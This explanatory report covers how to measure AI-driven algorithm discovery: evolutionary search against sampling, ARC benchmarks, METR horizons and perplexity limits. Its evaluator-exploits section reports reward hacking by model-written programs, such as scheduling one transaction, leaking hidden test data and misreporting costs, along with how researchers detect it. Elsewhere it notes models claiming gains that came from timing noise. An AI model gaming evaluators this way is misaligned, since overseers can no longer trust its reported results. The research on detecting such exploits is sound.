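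Their other baseline generated programs in batches. For each new program, it showed the model three working programs from the previous batch, with their scores. It picked these three at random, regardless of score. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems. It is a simple form of search, and it did better than plain sampling on four problems and worse on two. The results suggest that seeing earlier programs helps, while ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate rules for choosing them add little. The evidence is limited because ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, and a luckier run could have changed several of the results.

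Plain sampling did much worse in machine-learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours per competition. AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, beat it in eight of ten, but the batch method beat AIDE in six. Programs for these competitions almost always crashed at first, so Gideoni and colleagues had to give both plain sampling and the batch method some feedback, by letting them read the error messages and repair their programs.

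### Hints and a better formulation

A comparison also needs to give both methods the same prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre and using a particular optimization library. The system found the best packing in three out of three runs with this prompt, and in one out of three with a prompt that only stated the task. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. But Gideoni and colleagues also gave the expert prompt to their two baselines, and both found worse packings than they did without the advice. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to correct that system's typical mistakes.

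Changing the formulation of a problem had a larger effect than changing the search procedure. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. The usual formulation builds the function from a few polynomials, and the search chooses three coefficients. AlphaEvolve had used this formulation to improve the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials and allowed more of them. With the same $20 budget, those three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The researchers made this change themselves, so it should not be credited to the model or the search procedure.

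### No procedure wins everywhere

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested whether any one version of evolutionary search is reliably best. They broke two well-known procedures into parts and tested the parts. In total, they compared 30 procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The models had between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, and the problems were circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and an inequality.

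The study's baseline was a simple hill climb, which generates several variants of the best program so far, keeps the best, and repeats. The study therefore shows whether more complicated searches beat a simple one, but it doesn't test whether search beats plain sampling.

No procedure was reliably better than the hill climb. The most successful one used the best program as the parent 80 percent of the time and a random earlier program otherwise. It beat the hill climb on a majority of the 12 combinations in 91 percent of resampled comparisons. A procedure would do that well by chance 2.3 percent of the time, so about 0.7 of the 30 procedures tested should do so by chance alone. The complete OpenEvolve procedure came last, beating the hill climb on a majority of combinations in only 3 percent of comparisons. Each procedure ran only five times per combination, so the study could easily have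 missed modest differences.

Choosing a procedure during the search worked better than choosing one in advance. Gupta and colleagues simulated a strategy that starts 12 procedures, keeps five after a quarter of a full run, two at the halfway point and one after three quarters. It averaged 85.75 percent, compared with 84.35 for the hill climb and 82.49 for a single procedure picked at random. All three used the same total number of model outputs.

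Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, built a search that gives less credit to improvements that took more tokens. On 13 of 16 combinations of task and model, it reached the strongest competing method's final score with half the budget or less, which is a gain of at least one bit.

Rankings also depend on how many runs each method gets, and papers in this field often report only one. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve 40 times on each of the five tasks above, for 200 steps per run. On Cloudcast, EvoX had the lowest average score per run, but its best score from 40 runs was the highest of the three. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with 40. A method whose results vary widely can have a poor average and still produce the best single result.

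The Cloudcast reversal may not be entirely real. In their later study, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX's top-scoring program there had misreported its own costs. The Heilbronn result doesn't have this problem because its evaluator checks the points' positions itself.

### Evaluator exploits

An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without solving the task. The most striking one in *Evolution or Illusion?* was in a transaction scheduling task. Each test had three workloads of 100 transactions, and a program scored higher the sooner its schedule finished. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all of them appeared. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. It scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386.

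Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this exploit. At that rate, a single run has a 5 percent chance of finding it, and a set of 40 runs has an 87 percent chance. Running a method more often makes the measurement more reliable, but it also makes an exploit more likely to be the best result.

Selection then spreads the exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, because the search kept choosing programs with the exploit as parents. When Oved and colleagues removed the exploits, AdaEvolve's best score on this task fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of plain sampling.

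Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, found more flaws in evaluators that earlier papers had used:

- In a signal-processing task, a program that returned only two data points scored 0.926. The best result after they corrected the evaluator was 0.795.
- In a task about reordering the rows of a table, a program threw the table away and returned one constant row many times. It scored 0.994, while the best honest program scored 0.737.
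- In a task about balancing the load between processors, programs printed the hidden test data. The system passed the printout back to the model, and later programs contained the answers. The best score rose from 0.153 to 0.201.

The last exploit works only if a method feeds the output of earlier programs back to the model. Plain sampling doesn't do this, so this kind of leak makes evolutionary search look better than it is.

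Some exploits are harder to spot. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a Cloudcast program, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, that found the evaluator's functions in memory and used them to choose among several answers. Legitimate programs scored at most about 0.01 in that version of the task, so the researchers discarded any program that scored above 0.015. A cutoff like this removes obvious exploits, but it would also remove a real breakthrough. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second AI agent reads each successful program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. This catches exploits that score no higher than legitimate programs, if the second agent detects them.

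Noise can similarly mislead a search. Gideoni and colleagues had several methods design sequences of model calls for answering competition mathematics questions, and scored each design on three attempts per question. The winning designs did more than 10 percent worse on the next year's questions, while a simple majority vote did only about 5 percent worse. The methods had selected designs partly for their luck. After ten attempts per question, ShinkaEvolve's design and the one from plain sampling showed no clear difference.

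### When feedback contains the answer

Search has a much larger advantage when the evaluator's feedback contains information that the model lacks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, tested this in 1,750 runs, most of them on tasks where a model had to improve a set of instructions. In every round, the model saw examples of mistakes and proposed a revision. One method revised the best instructions so far, and the other went back to the original instructions. Building on the best instructions raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on average.

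A task about bank customers' questions shows why. The model had to write instructions for sorting the questions into 12 categories, but the category names appeared only in the feedback, which showed four mistakes at a time. When the model started from the original instructions each time, it saw the same four mistakes in every round and learned only four names. Accuracy on new questions was 32 percent, about what four categories out of 12 would give. When the model revised its best version instead, it kept the names it had learned and saw new mistakes, and accuracy reached 86 percent. Both methods included an extra instruction to copy facts from the feedback.

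Yang and Shi designed several of the tasks so that a model could do well only by learning from feedback, and they acknowledge that this favours a search that accumulates what it learns. The 24 points are therefore not a good guide to the gain on a typical discovery task. But the result shows that plain sampling can fail however many samples it draws, because a model is very unlikely to guess the names of 12 unknown categories.

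### Letting the model run the search

In most evolutionary systems, people write the rules for choosing what to show the model. EvoX and AdaEvolve adjust their rules during a run, but only within limits their designers set. AgentDiscover, built by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, leaves these decisions to the model. A coding agent (a model that can write and run programs) looks up earlier attempts in a database, runs its own experiments and decides when to submit a candidate. When it gets stuck or its record of the session becomes too long, it writes down what it has learned, and a new session starts with an empty context and the same database.

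The main comparison used Anthropic's kernel builder, a task in which a program must run in as few cycles as possible on a simulated processor. Every system used the same model, Claude Opus 5. The table gives the lowest cycle count each system reached at three levels of spending.

| Spending | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1,248 | 1,225 | 1,257 | 1,016 |
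| $50 | 1,213 | 1,153 | 1,214 | 976 |
| $100 | 1,174 | 1,098 | 1,148 | 960 |

No other system reached 1,016 cycles even with $118, so AgentDiscover was at least 4.7 times as fast as the others at reaching that threshold in that run, a gain of at least 2.2 bits. In a second run, it finished at 1,010 cycles and the best of the other systems at 1,139. It also did better at equal spending on five past AtCoder programming contests, and its programs would have placed first in all of them.

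The agents often used well-known search rules without being told to. In more than 2,500 database queries, they looked up which ideas had few attempts, which candidate was best for each idea and which parents had produced the best programs. Giving an agent control isn't enough by itself. CORAL also uses coding agents, but it did worse on the kernel task than EvoX, which doesn't. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to its fresh sessions and database.

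Their results on 11 other tasks are harder to interpret because each system could submit up to 100 candidates regardless of cost, and an agent that runs many experiments before each submission can do far more work per candidate. The study shows that one search procedure can be several times cheaper than another with the same model, but it has no plain-sampling baseline, so it doesn't show how much either gains over sampling.

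### Model strength, budget and type of task

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things. Gupta and colleagues tested fixed rules against a simple search, mostly with small models. AgentDiscover gave a much stronger model tools and control over the search. No fixed procedure was best, which even supports letting the system adapt its procedure to the problem, and both studies found that adapting helped.

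The type of task explains much of the remaining variation. All five systems in the AgentDiscover study got the same score on PRISM, so that task can't show which one searches better. Heilbronn, by contrast, rewards a long series of small improvements. On Heilbronn in the $20 comparison, ShinkaEvolve beat plain sampling by 7 percent and the batch method beat plain sampling by 9 percent. Gupta and colleagues also found that extra exploration produced some of its clearest gains on Heilbronn.

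Evolution's lead over plain sampling also depends on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the two geometric tasks with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again led by 17 to 26 percent on Heilbronn and by 7 percent or less on circle packing. But on Cloudcast, its lead was 53 to 59 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and at most 5 percent with GPT-5 mini. A measurement of how much the search procedure contributes to a speedup therefore applies only to the model and task tested.

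It is unclear whether search will matter more or less as models improve. A stronger model may write an excellent program on its first try, which leaves less for search to add, but it may also learn more from earlier results, which would make search more useful. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed changes to nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Search and plain sampling started out about equal, and search was ahead from the second round of 80 proposals on. Both methods had the same number of proposals but not the same number of tokens, so part of search's lead may come from a larger budget. None of these studies compared search with plain sampling using one of the strongest models of late 2026.

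The evidence therefore doesn't justify crediting the search procedure by default when a model-based system makes a discovery. The model probably accounts for much more of the speedup than search does on most tasks, although nobody has measured the model's share on the tasks in these studies. The case for crediting search is strongest on Heilbronn, where evolution kept a large lead over plain sampling at equal token cost with two models, and the researchers found no exploits in the evaluator.

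## Does the number measure the system or the set-up?

Splitting a speedup between a model and its search procedure assumes that the speedup describes the system, but there are three reasons to doubt this. People choose the search space, and a small change to it can enormously change the amount of work blind search needs. Most speedups leave out the computation used in training. And a system that has memorized a solution looks just like one that finds it on the first try. When two systems are compared on the same task, the work blind search needs cancels out, but training and memorization still matter.

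### One extra operation

Suppose a programming language has 32 equally likely instructions, so that each takes 5 bits, and the only program that solves a task has 12 instructions. The solution is then 60 bits long, and blind search over programs of that length needs 2^60 tries on average. A system that finds the solution after trying 1,000 candidates has a speedup of about 10¹⁵, or 50 bits.

Ten of those 12 instructions sort a list. The language's designer now removes an instruction that the solution doesn't use and puts a built-in "sort" in its place. The solution shrinks to three instructions, or 15 bits, and blind search needs only 32,768 tries. With the same 1,000 candidates, the system's speedup is now 33, or 5 bits. The speedup has fallen by 45 bits, although the system hasn't changed. Even a system that is right on its first try can't score above 15 bits in the new language.

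Designers often make such choices. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) discusses a puzzle from ARC, a set of tests in which the solver must work out from a few examples how to turn one coloured grid into another. One solution crops the grid to its top-left quarter, recolours it, mirrors it to the right and mirrors the result downwards. In a language with 100 operations, there are 100 million four-step programs. Adding an operation that mirrors in both directions at once would shorten the solution to three steps, and only about a million programs are that length. Searches of this kind often stop at three or four steps, so one extra operation can determine whether they find a solution.

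### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently proved in the 1960s that the choice of language has a limited effect on program length. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x in language U, and K_V(x) the same for language V. If both languages can express every possible computation, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program in U that interprets V. The constant c is the same for every x.

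In the example, a program in the old language can define "sort" once, using 50 bits plus a few for the definition, and then call it any number of times. A solution that sorts a thousand lists is therefore only about 50 bits longer in the old language, rather than 45,000. This difference is negligible for a solution of a million bits.

The guarantee is much weaker for speedups, because the number of programs a blind search must try grows exponentially with program length. A difference of 50 bits multiplies it by about 10¹⁵. The constant c also has no upper limit. Someone who wants to make 1,000 particular tasks look easy can design a language in which the first bit of a program determines whether the next ten bits pick an answer from a stored list. The theorem still holds for this language, even though all 1,000 solutions are now 11 bits long and every other program is only one bit longer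 than before.

The theorem also covers only program length. A program that runs through an interpreter takes longer to run, which matters if the baseline is Levin search. The theorem also doesn't apply to restricted languages like the one in *DeepCoder*, which can't express every computation.

### Who pays for training?

Suppose training a system costs $10 million, after which it solves tasks for $10 each, while blind search would cost $1 million per task. If n tasks share the training cost,

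speedup = 1,000,000 / (10,000,000/n + 10).

| Tasks sharing the training cost | Cost per task | Speedup | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000,010 | 0.1 | −3.3 |
| 10 | $1,000,010 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | $10,010 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 1 million | $20 | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| 1 billion | $10.01 | 99,900 | 16.6 |

Leaving out training gives 16.6 bits in every row. The network that guided Levin tree search through Sokoban was tested on 1,000 levels, but it would take about 530,000 for search to contribute as much to the total as training.

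For a general-purpose model, nobody can say what n should be, because the model that finds an algorithm also writes emails, and no rule settles how much of its training to count toward the algorithm. The training text also took effort to produce, since it records centuries of searching by people. The search efficiency K of an amoeba similarly leaves out the evolution that produced its ability to follow gradients.

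Whether to count the cost of training depends on the decision. A company choosing whether to use an existing model can ignore it, because the money is already spent. Anyone comparing ways to build a solver has to include it. Some researchers make training costs easy to count by training from scratch on the test's own puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network that trained for 1.5 hours on one graphics card. It solved 44 percent of 400 puzzles, so the 67 cents comes to about 0.4 cents per solved puzzle. That includes training but not the work on earlier versions of the design.

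### Recall and search

If a model's training data contain the solution to a task, the model may write it out on its first try and get the highest possible speedup. In Achille and Soatto's theory, such data share all of the solution's information, so the entire speedup counts as a benefit of learning rather than an error. But this speedup is a poor guide to how the model will do on tasks whose solutions nobody has written down.

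One way to check for recall is to test the model on problems published after its training cutoff. Suppose it solves 60 percent of the problems from the year before the cutoff and 40 percent of those from the year after. Memory may explain the gap, but with 100 problems in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 percentage points. The newer problems may also be harder. Results from people, or from a model with a later cutoff, can help show whether they are.

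A recent date doesn't guarantee that a problem is new. It may be an old problem in different words, or need only a standard method with different numbers. Developers may also use newer text in late stages of training, and an agent with internet access can look up a published answer. The test also expires, because the next model's training data will probably include it. Unsolved problems are the best protection because no text can contain a full solution, although the model may still recall parts of one.

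Keeping the test secret also helps less than it used to. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, describes a run in which the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is ARC's own colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The secret puzzles would then resemble something in the training data even if nobody had leaked them. The foundation believes developers have trained models this heavily on puzzles like those in its first two tests, whether deliberately or not.

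### Chollet's argument

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), who designed ARC, argues that a test of skill alone can't measure intelligence, because developers can give a system any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. His example is a table that stores a good action for each situation. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data from a simulator, the table could play any video game well, but it couldn't handle anything far from what it had stored.

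He saw the same weakness in OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights for different tasks, his formula averages

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

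Generalization difficulty reflects how much of the solution the training doesn't supply, priors are what the system knows from the start, and experience is what it learns along the way. Chollet measures priors as the fraction of the solution's length that the starting knowledge saves. If a system comes with the "sort" operation from the earlier example, it saves 45 of 60 bits, so its priors are 0.75. This lowers the system's score in Chollet's formula, but would raise its speedup over blind search in the old language. Both measures depend on the choice of language, and nobody can calculate Chollet's exactly because it uses Kolmogorov complexity.

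Chollet also gives an example of how much priors matter. People are good at finding a short tour of a few cities on a map. When researchers asked for the longest tour instead, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest city. If there is one shortest and one longest tour, blind search takes equally long to find either, so people's results must differ because one task suits human abilities better.

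*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence "reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency" but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. The doubt is reasonable. How a system acquired its skill doesn't matter for many practical purposes, but it does when someone uses results on familiar tasks to predict results on unfamiliar ones.

### ARC from brute force to language models

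Chollet designed ARC to test the ability to learn new rules while limiting the knowledge a solver needs. In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20 percent of the secret puzzles by brute-force search over grid operations its author had written by hand. Later systems used a language model to generate thousands of candidate programs per puzzle, tested them on the examples, and used the model again to revise the best ones. By 2024, models trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles had reached about 55 percent.

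Ferré objects that sampling on this scale is itself a form of brute force, and that a model may only be retrieving the answer to a similar training puzzle. The worry about retrieval is justified. The brute-force objection is fair as a complaint about how much computation sampling uses, but a few thousand tries is far fewer than the 2^900 or more that blind search could need to find a 60-token Python program.

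The second test, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about ten times as long as those in the first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score was 24.03 percent in 2025 and 91.25 percent in the results of 4 December 2026. Competition systems must run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard using a compressed open model. Several agents independently wrote and tested programs, and another agent revised their answers.

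Built-in knowledge can still make a search extremely cheap. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes an evolutionary program search with hand-written pattern detectors and no neural network, which solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 per puzzle. In December 2025, a start-up called Poetiq scored 75 percent on the public set for just under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The evolutionary search was about 40,000 times cheaper per solved puzzle, but the comparison is misleading because Poetiq's language model also solved many puzzles that the evolutionary search couldn't.

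### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for playing these games, gives the official score for each completed level as

score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number that a slightly better than average person needed on a first attempt. A system that takes 100 actions when the person needed 10 scores 1 percent. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. The ratio h/a has the same form as a speedup, but with a person as the baseline instead of blind search. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person is one bit behind and scores 25 percent.

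Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can do any amount of planning between moves without raising its count. Zeng, Wang and colleagues use this in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their system has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan inside it. With this set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, compared with 13.33 percent without it. The score therefore measures how few observations a system needs rather than how much it searches in total.

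Recall can also produce a perfect score here. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying moves that people made. Official scores come only from private games, which are deliberately different from the public ones.

On the private games, the best models scored below 1 percent in March 2026 and 7.78 percent in July. The table gives some later results in the foundation's standard set-up and with a "provider adapter".

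| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter also cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to about $19,000, and the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

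The set-up affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning was switched off. She also describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, in which only Astra used the adapter. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

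The adapter is a general tool, so the higher scores are probably a better guide to what these models can do in practice. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a set-up designed for particular games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a version of one game with such a set-up and 0 percent without it. On another game, it scored 0 percent with or without the set-up.

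### When the blind cost cancels

The best reply to the objection about search spaces is that many comparisons don't need a blind baseline. Suppose systems X and Y solve the same task at costs c_X and c_Y, and the blind cost is B. The ratio of their speedups is

(B/c_X) / (B/c_Y) = c_Y/c_X.

The difference between two systems' speedups on the same task doesn't depend on B, the number of candidates blind search needs. If X needs 1,000 candidates and Y needs 4,000 for the task with the 60-bit solution, their speedups are 50 and 48 bits. If the language includes "sort" and they need the same numbers of candidates, their speedups are 5 and 3 bits. X is ahead by 2 bits in both cases, and calculating that lead doesn't require an estimate of B.

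The same is true of an average over several tasks, if researchers average the bits. Suppose X needs 1,000 candidates for this task and 4,000 for a second one, while Y needs 4,000 and 1,000. Their average bits are equal in any language, but which system has the higher average raw speedup can depend on the language. If the second solution has 40 bits in both languages, the first task dominates the average in the old language and X looks four times better than Y, while the second task dominates in the new language and Y looks four times better than X.

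Cancellation leaves open how to count training and whether a system recalled its answer or searched for it, because both affect the systems' own costs. It also requires the same threshold for success and the same unit of cost. If only one system works in a language with a built-in "sort", the number of candidates tried is a poor unit, and computing time is better. The advantage of having "sort" then appears as a lower cost for that system.

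Putting different tasks on one scale requires a blind baseline, and the arbitrary choice of baseline can reverse the ranking. Suppose X has solved only the first task and Y only the second, each with 1,000 candidates. X is 20 bits ahead of Y in the old language but 25 bits behind in the new one. Chis-Ciure and Levin's figures for the amoeba and the flatworm have the same weakness. The gap between their figures depends so heavily on how the two problem spaces were defined that it can't show which organism searches better.

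Researchers can limit this problem by choosing the language before they see any results, or by repeating the calculation in several languages and keeping only the conclusions that hold in all of them. A rough blind baseline is enough to check that a task can't easily be solved by chance. ARC-AGI-3 allows at most one random success in 10,000 tries per level, with some leeway for the introductory levels. In the first level of one public game, random play wins once in 355 tries.

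## How do measures based on people, money and text prediction compare?

ARC-AGI-3 compares a system with a person instead of with blind search, and other common measures don't use blind search either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents against the money or time that people would need. OpenAI's leaders favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Most of these measures are easier to obtain or understand than a speedup over blind search, but those based on people stop working once systems can do what people can't.

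### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people would make more progress at improving something than an AI agent would for the same money. On smaller budgets, the agent makes more progress. The measure is based on the assumption that agents find easy improvements cheaply but stop finding new ones sooner than people do.

METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their improvements. Together, these took about 142 hours of work and saved 9.8 percent of the training time, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had a language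 model estimate the effort behind every improvement, then used the interviews to correct the estimates. The corrected figure was about 16 hours per 1 percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

Six models then tried to improve on the record of March 2026, each with a budget of about $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the programs again. Training times vary from run to run, and these two models had counted runs that were fast by chance as improvements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had horizons of $2,300 and $3,300, with final gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively.

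METR also calculated GPT-5.5's horizon for human costs of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1 percent, and got $160 and $9,400 respectively. The agent and people have made equal progress at the horizon, so each figure gives a point on GPT-5.5's curve. The table compares those points with people's progress at METR's main rate of $2,500 per 1 percent.

| GPT-5.5's spending | Gain | Cost of the same gain from people | People's cost divided by GPT-5.5's |
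|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | 0.16% | $400 | 2.5 |
| $2,300 | 0.92% | $2,300 | 1 |
| $9,400 | 0.94% | $2,350 | 0.25 |

The last column is a speedup in dollars with people as the baseline, and the horizon is the point where that speedup falls to 1. The table shows that the agent gained almost nothing from its last $7,000, and why the horizon depends so much on the human price. For Opus 4.8, raising that price tenfold raises the horizon 120-fold, from $120 to $14,400. METR's two curves are production functions like those Hanson proposed, and they contain more information than the point where they cross.

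METR lists several limits of the horizon. It covers only agents working alone, although people helped by agents may do better than either alone. It suits problems where progress is steady, because nobody can estimate the price of a rare breakthrough from a few examples. The horizon will be shorter if other agents have already found the easy improvements, and training on the problem can distort it. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, one model applied later improvements from memory, so METR didn't use those results. The quality of the changes also matters, since the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected some of the rest as too closely fitted to the exact target.

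METR (2026) judged a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it performed strongly on a budget version of the speedrun. The $3,300 figure describes the models of mid-2026, so the best current horizon is probably longer.

### The time horizon

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, uses people's time instead of their wages. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

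chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success declines on longer tasks. If β is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the model succeeds on 80 percent of 10-hour tasks. A horizon of a week therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do a week's work.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about one human work week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles every 3.6 months.

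Hernández-Orallo's scale of ability has the same structure but uses search effort instead of human time. People do some tasks quickly only because evolution or schooling has prepared them, so the two scales can rank tasks differently. Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

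The time horizon covers many tasks, while an expenditure horizon describes one problem. But the time horizon usually counts each attempt as a pass or a fail, which discards information when scores are graded. It also doesn't fix how much the model may spend, so two models with the same time horizon can differ greatly in cost. The expenditure horizon includes the cost of both the model's tokens and its experiments, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most NanoGPT runs.

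Neither measure carries over easily to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated time horizons from models' benchmark scores and compared them with what OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from differences in what counts as a task or a success, but the gap is too large to ignore. In METR's update, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Program search is less exposed to this problem because it already needs an automatic evaluator.

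### Limits based on perplexity

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss on text it has not seen is its average surprise per token:

loss = −(1/L) × (the sum of ln P(token) over L tokens),

where P(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and "loss" mean the same thing. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

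*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Under this proposal, a company would not go past a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

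Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

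Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The table gives some of Anthropic's figures, as reported by the Chinese writer 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. The scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index.

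| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

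Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best reasoning models with downloadable weights improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress (95 percent range 35 to 75 percent) would have continued without any fall in perplexity. Companies under a limit would probably work harder on other improvements, so the slowdown could be smaller than this estimate suggests.

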